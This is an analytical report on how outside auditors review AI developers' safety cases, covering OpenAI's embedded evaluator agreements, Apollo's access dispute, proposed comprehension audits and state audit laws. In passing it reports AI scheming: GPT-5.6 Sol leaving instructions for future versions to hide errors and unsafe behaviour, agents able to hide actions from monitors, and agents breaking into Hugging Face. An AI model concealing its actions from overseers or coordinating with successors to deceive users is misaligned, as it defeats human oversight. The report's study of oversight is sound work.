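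DeepMind could repair the safety case by lowering the level of stealth it considers dangerous. The existing test results would then have to be reassessed, because a model that falls short of the best humans may still match an ordinary employee. DeepMind could keep its records of what the model did, but it would need a new pass mark and probably better human comparisons, since the existing ones were few and noisy. Alternatively, it could restrict the claim to a particular deployment with specified oversight. Reviewers would then have to establish that this oversight existed and worked.

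Of the 20 defeaters, one concerns the top-level claim, 11 concern the premise about how harm arises and eight concern the tests. If DeepMind had written better tests and asked for a re-review of those alone, the other 12 defeaters would have remained open. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the total. A case with 19 of 20 resolved would look strong on this measure, even if the last one was a good reason to reject the first premise. METR's severity scale avoids this problem because it grades each issue by its effect on the conclusion.

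In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that test results for one version of a model are not enough for a decision with such high stakes. They also want evidence that DeepMind controls later changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering and can resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. Better tests cannot provide this evidence. A reviewer would have to examine the company itself, which goes beyond a limited re-review of the published argument.

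### DeepMind's response and the release decision

The reviewers noticed many of the defects on a first reading. They say that with closer contact with the developer, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing material, such as a model of the system and a full analysis of routes to harm, before doing more work. This seems a sensible remedy for an incomplete case, but it works only if the developer responds. Without that contact, the reviewers spent part of their four person-months writing their own versions of the missing material.

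DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly. The reviewers invited it to comment on the draft but do not say whether it did.

The reviewers also could not tell from Google's documents whether the safety case had supported a release or was only a piece of research. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company tested its models for deceptive alignment, and an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety test results and informs release decisions. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model, cites the safety case. But in a later version of its safety framework, DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory.

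The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision. That is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research, since nobody expects a research paper to include a full hazard log. If DeepMind relied on it to deploy the model, the lack of a full log is serious. The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case, and the reviewers knew of no pending decision that their objections could have suspended.

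## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the problem of missing access

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could at least read the whole published argument. But an auditor who cannot see the evidence may have to report that they could not reach a conclusion.

The UK's AI Security Institute had this problem in April 2026, after it broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not run the tests it needed to check the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

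In November OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside assessors a closer view of its work. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreements, one of the four, Apollo Research, complained publicly that the company had set too narrow a scope for its assessment.

### What the companies promised

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company with an employee's access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" at his. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

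Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that a misaligned model might do damage inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn by testing the model alone. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators often get too little information and time as well, which makes their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

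On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could keep that promise while showing the auditor very little. OpenAI says that its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

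OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its own safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. In effect, a developer would have to present a safety case before the model passed the limit. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce this.

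They want to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. An auditor might therefore be unable to tell whether a safety case was required, let alone whether it was sound.

### The four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. It gave each assessor a different subject and different access. The table lists both, using Mowshowitz's quotations and descriptions.

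| Assessor | Subject | Access | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions), training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
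| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

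Transluce has the job closest to auditing a safety case, since it reads the documents and judges whether the tests are good enough. Goodfire's job looks more like helping with safety research, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff.

METR got less than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR had also said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

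None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

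### What Apollo may see

Apollo planned to send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI has already published a possible example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

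Apollo is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Overseers would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make all four claims with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. If OpenAI accepts this, a failure to reach a conclusion on even one claim would leave a gap in its safety case.

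For this work OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning runs (with the model's reasoning where available) and a way to query intermediate versions of models. The access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

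The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with people OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest people to authorise. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations and do its work on OpenAI's computers.

These restrictions make an auditor's work harder because staff often know which records to ask for. A monitoring log records what the monitor caught, but an engineer may know that the monitor was switched off for a week. To tell the auditor, the engineer must either be on the list or accept that OpenAI will learn of the contact.

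OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make staff even more cautious. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they said that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to outside oversight.

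Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* describes a letter in which the researchers say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI was justified, an employee who is unsure what they may share has good reason to tell an assessor less.

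### What Apollo may publish

Apollo will write one report on training incentives and another on its other three claims. It can describe its methods, state its conclusions and list any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

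Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI vouches for it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor missed part of a model's internal use. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the records. If it couldn't access those records, it would need an attestation from OpenAI. Without one, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to vouch for something relevant to its third claim, but could not repeat what the engineer had said. Readers would know that the evidence was incomplete, but not whether the missing part was serious.

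This is still better than the terms of an earlier pilot, in which the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers could examine internal code and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified its claim that it had patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards.

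Reuters' sources said that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Apollo's terms are consistent with OpenAI's account and include no general veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's spring reviews. But freedom to publish is of limited use to an auditor who has not seen the evidence, and the companies' worries about trade secrets also affect access. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch embedded teams as they work.

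### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that this scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act according to their developers' goals.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also reports that he was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

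The disputed part is reinforcement learning, and Chen confirmed that the run used more computing power than any of OpenAI's other reinforcement learning runs. It appears to be the same run that METR is examining. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee known as roon instead described it as the complete training history of a frontier model, which would normally also include the stages before reinforcement learning.

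Meinke and Chen could both be right about the facts, because the largest run in the company's history can contain an enormous amount of material and still be one part of one model's training. They may also be talking about different periods, since Chen was defending the initial access and Meinke was complaining about the whole assessment.

The size of the run matters less to an auditor than which claims they can test with it. The run's rewards and transcripts could show whether it encouraged subversion, but not whether earlier training had. METR had made a similar point about Anthropic's sabotage report in March. The transcripts would also help Apollo judge whether monitors can detect subversive reasoning, at least in training. To test the second claim, Apollo would need to run strong evaluations on the resulting model. Apollo could not test the third claim with this material alone, because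 training records cannot show what models did when OpenAI's staff later used them.

Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement, which already fell short of Altman's pledge. Nightingale expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

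That prediction depends on what OpenAI ends up providing, which is still unclear. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement is inaccurate. Talks were continuing on 5 December, and nobody had given a date for Apollo's final report. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Even if OpenAI fully meets those terms, Apollo may therefore have too little information for such an evaluation.

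### Remedies for missing access

The right remedy depends on why the evidence is missing. If OpenAI withholds a document to protect a trade secret, a third party might be able to review it for Apollo. If OpenAI never kept the relevant logs, it has to make a narrower claim or start collecting new evidence. If the two sides disagree about what the assessment covers, they need someone with the authority to decide.

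| Remedy | What the reported agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Wider access | Apollo can ask for more and suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides |
| A narrower claim | Apollo can limit its conclusions; OpenAI has no reported duty to narrow its own claims |
| A published statement of limits | Apollo can describe its restrictions, the effect of redactions and any refused attestation |
| A neutral reader for confidential evidence | No reported provision |
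| Referral to the board | No reported provision |

**Wider access** is the most direct remedy, but assessors also need enough time and staff to use it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but was given four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

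Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A better contract could give assessors some of that power. OpenAI says that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. For each claim, the contract could list the records the assessor needs and the date by which the company must hand them over. The assessor could then point to a missing item instead of arguing about what "selected" models or "relevant" data meant.

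**A narrower claim** lets the auditor reach a useful conclusion from the evidence it has. For example, Apollo might be able to confirm that it found no incentive for subversion in one reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI could not use that finding to justify internal deployment if the decision depended on all four claims.

The remedy that Apollo's agreement provides most clearly is a published statement of limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Financial auditors have a formal version, the disclaimer of opinion. The statement prevents readers from mistaking silence for approval, but it does not produce the missing evidence. It may also come too late if Apollo waits for its final report. Meinke spoke up while OpenAI could still widen the access,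 and Chen objected to the timing as well as the content. A contract should specify whether an assessor may describe its limits during the work.

**A neutral reader** would examine confidential evidence and report only whether it supports the disputed conclusion. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes a more limited role, in which an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to leave out of the public version and record the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. That would help if Apollo had seen the evidence but could not publish it. If Apollo had not seen it, the reader would also need to be able to assess scheming. People who can do this and have no ties to the industry are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of DeepMind's case, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths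 with the people being assessed.

Technology can replace the neutral reader in some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark run through secure computation in just over a minute, and another arrangement in which Google cannot see an evaluator's prompts. These methods suit tests with fixed questions but are much less useful for searching training records, where the assessor does not know in advance what to look for.

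**Referral to the board** would suit a dispute about scope, because directors can order staff to hand over records. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). An assessor who suspected that OpenAI was withholding evidence for commercial reasons could ask the board to honor that commitment. The directors would still be judging their own company, so a referral is less independent than review by a neutral reader. The dismissed researchers wrote to several of OpenAI's safety oversight groups, but such a letter does not oblige anyone to release evidence.

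The reported agreements also do not include a hold on training or internal use while Apollo lacks the evidence it needs. This gives OpenAI an incentive to withhold a damaging document if disclosing it could lead to a hold. A contract could remove that incentive by treating a claim as unproven until the auditor has seen the agreed evidence. OpenAI could fairly object that an auditor might then stall a training run by repeatedly asking for more material, which is another reason to settle the list of records before the work begins.

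## Comprehension audits, a proposal with holds and appeals

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's reported agreements let the company decide what happens after an outside auditor objects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) propose that an AI company commit in advance to pausing certain work after a failed audit until the auditors have checked the fix.

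A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. That can no longer be assumed, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that a person's approval is meaningless if that person doesn't understand the work. Although the audit doesn't examine a safety case, many of their rules for what happens after a failed audit could also apply to a rejected safety case.

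### How the audit works

The auditors examine one "contribution" at a time, meaning a unit of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. They pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but they must answer the questions themselves.

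For every important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team must be able to answer the auditors' questions. The team must explain its design, its code and how it made its decisions, but it does not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. The auditors check whether the team had this understanding when it approved the work, and the team fails the audit if they find even one critical gap.

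### The six states

After an audit, a contribution is in one of six states.

| State | What stops | Who owns the fix | Deadline | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing | Nobody; any recommendations are optional | None | Nothing to lift |
| Conditional pass | No stated pause | The manager responsible for the contribution | Set with the conditions | The auditors verify the required changes |
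| Failure | Release and internal use of any system that depends on the contribution | An executive who leads the responsible organisation | Set in the finding | The auditors verify the fix |
| Unable to assess | The same as for a failure | No named owner | The time allowed for the meeting has already run out | The meeting takes place |
| Appeal pending | Whatever the audit had already stopped | The existing owner | None stated for the ruling | A verified fix, or a ruling that changes the restriction |
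| Remediation verified | Nothing | The owner has finished | None | The audit's restrictions have ended |

METR set no deadline for the corrections it expected from Anthropic. Under this proposal, even a conditional pass comes with a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it.

The rules are less clear about what must stop after a failure. Bodkin and colleagues write in their introduction that the contributors pause development as well as release, but their detailed procedure mentions only release and use. A company that adopted the proposal would have to decide whether a team may keep building on the failed work.

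A contribution becomes "unable to assess" if the meeting doesn't happen within the allowed time, so a team can't escape a hold by never being available. But the rule would not have settled Apollo's dispute with OpenAI, because it covers missed meetings, not withheld records. The hold also ends once the meeting takes place, before the auditors have graded it, which would be too early for a safety case.

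### One failure from draft report to repair

Bodkin and colleagues include a fictional failure that they generated with Anthropic's Claude Fable model and then edited. In it, a five-person team has built software that tries different fine-tuning settings and automatically sends the best resulting version of a model to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the software. Someone reviewed every change, but the team was merging three times as much code as before, with fewer comments per line.

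In the meeting, the team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The auditors pass the team on design but fail it on the software, and so fail the contribution.

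The example ends with the grade and the required repairs. The general procedure supplies the other steps:

1. The auditors send a draft report to the people who attended, who have a fixed period in which to request corrections.
2. The auditors respond to the requests and issue the final report to the team, its managers, the company's leaders and whoever oversees safety.
3. An executive becomes responsible for the fix and receives a deadline. The software stops promoting models, and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it.
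4. The team finds out whether the software ever promoted an unfinished run, corrects the scoring and learns how the code works.
5. The executive tells the auditors that the fix is ready. They hold a follow-up limited to the required repairs and report on it.
6. If the auditors are satisfied, the contribution moves to "remediation verified" and the restrictions end.

Bodkin and colleagues describe the fifth step only for conditional passes, but presumably intend it for failures too. The step is a limited re-review, and whether it is adequate depends on how the auditors define the repair. If an unfinished run did reach the queue, other teams may have built on a bad model, and a follow-up that checked only the scoring rule would miss that. The example avoids this problem by including a search for past errors in the repair.

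Nuclear regulation has a similar hold for individuals. Under the federal rules, as published by FindLaw, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may require an operator who has not met the requalification requirements to complete extra training and submit evidence of it before returning to licensed duties. A comprehension audit restricts the work rather than the person doing it. Bodkin and colleagues do not want a failure to lead to disciplinary action or bad performance reviews, partly so that staff have less reason to bluff.

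### Appealing to the review board

The contributors or their managers can appeal to an audit review board, which also supervises the auditors. The board might be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or an internal team at the company. An internal board would be a weak safeguard if the company wanted to overturn an outside auditor's finding.

The board relies mainly on the original meeting. The auditors must keep their preparation notes and a recording, transcript or minutes in tamper-proof storage, and the board usually meets both sides to discuss the disagreement. It may appoint a new team to repeat the audit, but Bodkin and colleagues discourage this because the contributors would have had more time to study. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeat audits as a check on audit quality, in which their "auditor of auditors" could have a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access.

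Every restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the team completes the fix or the board changes the restriction. If appealing lifted the hold, a team with a release due next week would have good reason to appeal even with a weak case. But a mistaken auditor can make the company lose time it can't recover, and the proposal sets no time limit for the board's ruling.

Existing safety laws differ on whether an appeal suspends an order. Under Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 24* (1974), an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which orders an employer to put something right. An appeal suspends a prohibition notice, which orders the employer to stop a dangerous activity, only if the tribunal agrees.

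Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, an appeal by default suspends an order against a pilot's or aviation company's certificate, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declares an emergency. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review that declaration, and the Board has five days to decide. The Board must decide the appeal within 60 days of filing. According to *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the FAA decided in 1990 that it should generally revoke a certificate immediately if the holder had proved unqualified.

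A team that can't explain its own safety-relevant software has arguably shown that it is unqualified too, so it seems right to keep the hold during an appeal. In return, the company should get a ruling by a fixed deadline. A board might also need the British tribunal's power to suspend a restriction temporarily, especially if the hold would mean withdrawing a model that customers already use.

### New evidence in a safety case

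The limit on preparation time makes sense for a test of what people understood in the past, but it would be a mistake for most safety cases. Developers often need weeks to run the missing experiments, and auditors should want them to do so.

A dispute about a Chevron installation in the North Sea illustrates the difference. In April 2013, visiting inspectors decided that corrosion had made the stairs and gratings near its helideck unsafe, and they served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, and in July it removed the metalwork for testing. Everything passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe. The inspector who served the notice argued that the tribunal should ignore these results because he could not have known them at the time.

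In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal could use later evidence about the metal's condition at the time the inspector served the notice. The tribunal would have upheld a modified notice on the information the inspector had, but it cancelled the notice because later tests showed that the danger had not existed. The court did not consider the cancellation a criticism of the inspector, and suggested that he might feel freer to act if an appeal could correct a mistake.

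An oral examination in July can't show what a research team understood in April, because the team may have learned it in May. Many safety-case claims can be checked later, just as tests in July could show how strong a piece of steel had been in April. If a developer has kept the version of the model that the auditor assessed, it can test that version again and learn whether the original claim was true.

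If the developer has retrained the model or added safeguards, new test results apply to a different system from the one the auditor rejected. Good results might justify lifting the hold, but they would not show that the auditor was wrong to refuse. In that case, the developer should ask for a limited re-review instead of an appeal.

Even when the system hasn't changed, the developer may not need to appeal. Chevron had to appeal because the inspector had no power to withdraw a notice that had taken effect immediately. An AI auditor can examine the new evidence and change its mind, as METR did over parts of Anthropic's sabotage report. An appeal is more useful when the auditor has seen the evidence and the two sides still disagree about what it means.

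After a failed audit, the proposal pauses even non-public use of dependent systems for testing. Applied strictly to a safety case, this rule could prevent the developer from collecting the evidence that would end the hold, so it would need an exception for tests under agreed security conditions.

A team can also pass a comprehension audit with a poor argument. In a second fictional example, an engineer sees a six-point swing on a benchmark, reruns the test with a new random seed and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result when asked. The auditors recommend more rigour but still pass the team, because the engineer understands what was done and can discuss the flaw. In a safety case that relied on the benchmark, the unjustified omission would be a defeater, however well the engineer understood it.

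### Repeated failures

The consequences are heavier when a failure is more severe or the responsible unit has a worse recent record. After repeated failures, or a single failure that affects a critical system, the company has to suspend the unit's authority to release, roll back the affected releases and adopt additional safeguards. If the failures are systemic, it also has to revise its safety framework and address the causes across its research organisation.

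Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many failures count as repeated, and they leave such thresholds to the company's safety framework. Sampling also limits how quickly a pattern can appear. If a share *p* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If failures are independent and occur in 25% of audits, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a 10% failure rate, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one, but only about a 66% chance of finding at least two anywhere in the company. The chance of finding two in the same unit could be much lower, so the auditors would probably need to return to a unit after its first failure instead of waiting for it to be randomly selected again.

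Rollback may also be harder than it sounds. A company can restore an earlier version of a program fairly easily, but if a flaw has affected a model's training, removing it may require retraining. The company may not even be able to detect the flaw in the finished model.

### Who enforces the hold

The company's engineering and research leaders would enforce the restrictions, and the auditors would monitor compliance. One objection is that leaders under pressure to release a model would have to stop themselves. Britain's prohibition notices have more force, because breaching one is a criminal offence even if a tribunal later cancels the notice.

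Bodkin and colleagues address this objection in their discussion of competitive pressure. They expect independent auditors and transparent reporting to make it harder for a company to weaken the audits, and they argue that leaders have their own reasons to keep understanding the research. They concede that an outside mandate binding competing companies would be the strongest protection. They also favour mandatory external audits in which the company does not choose the auditor, to reduce conflicts of interest.

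That answer is reasonable for a mandatory system but much weaker for a voluntary one. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company's cooperation may not feel free to call out its failures. Publishing individual reports is optional, and the procedure has no specific step for an auditor who finds that the leaders have ignored a hold.

The procedure is also untested. Bodkin and colleagues say that they lack real-world experience and that their grading rules are immature, and no company appears to have tried the audits since. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding. One test of success would be whether auditors who graded separately agreed on at least 90% of the ratings. If the audits found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff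 understood their work or the audits had failed to detect what they didn't know. The company would have to review and respond to the findings but would not have to stop any work, so even a successful pilot would leave the holds untested.

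## State audit laws in Illinois, California and New York

Bodkin and colleagues concede that a company's promise to hold back a model would be stronger if a law backed it. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California followed in September with two laws about auditors. New York's legislators had already dropped an audit requirement from their own law. In all three states, an auditor's refusal does not stop a developer from using or releasing a model.

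### What the Illinois auditor decides

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the act, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

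The annual audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

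The Illinois Act gives auditors a right of access to materials but doesn't mention interviews. It protects employees who report dangers to the state, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't list auditors. An engineer in Illinois who wanted to warn an auditor about a faulty monitor would therefore be little better off than one at OpenAI who wanted to warn Apollo.

The auditor must decide whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, not whether a model is safe. The Act lists topics that a framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could comply fully with a weak framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and recommend any ways to improve compliance.

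If a developer's framework commits it to making a safety case before release, the auditor must still check that the developer made one. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who finds that a published top-level claim is false may have found a breach. But the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect many developers whose claims are unproven rather than false.

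### What follows an adverse report in Illinois

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must normally describe and justify what it removes.

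State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act grants access only "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. Still, the Act gives the attorney general no clear right to see the full report, and the attorney general might need it most when the developer has redacted the evidence for a bad finding.

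The Act doesn't require the developer to respond to an adverse finding or correct the defect, and it provides no appeal. An adverse report is not in itself a violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and would have to show that the developer broke one of the Act's rules, for example by failing to comply with its own framework or by making a misleading statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that needs an audit, and $3 million for each later violation.

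The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied, but the Act gives no instructions for an auditor who lacks the evidence to decide. Its list of punishable violations includes failing to have the required audit but not obstructing one. The attorney general could argue that an audit conducted without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. That argument seems good, but a court would have to accept it.

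From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement that lists its owners and contacts. A developer that gives false information in the statement can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. The Illinois General Assembly did not make a satisfactory audit a similar condition, or set a daily penalty for leaving a serious audit finding open.

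### California's registered auditors and designated verifiers

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Under the registration law, from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

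It is unclear whether a review of a safety case would count. An audit of the controls behind a large developer's published framework probably would, because Californian law already requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A review like METR's, which examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported a conclusion about risk, might not count. An organisation that did such reviews in California would still have good reason to register.

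For a developer that wants to repair its safety case, the most useful part of AB 1405 is its rules on what a registered auditor must report. For each deficiency, the auditor must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address it. The report must also identify anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This would make Apollo's "meta-transparency" a legal duty in a covered audit, at least towards the developer. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone else, and neither law requires the developer to publish it, reply to it or fix anything.

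SB 813 adds a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must set criteria for designating auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, poor documentation and misleading audit reports. A designated organisation may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on its findings. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to say which developers it assessed or what it found.

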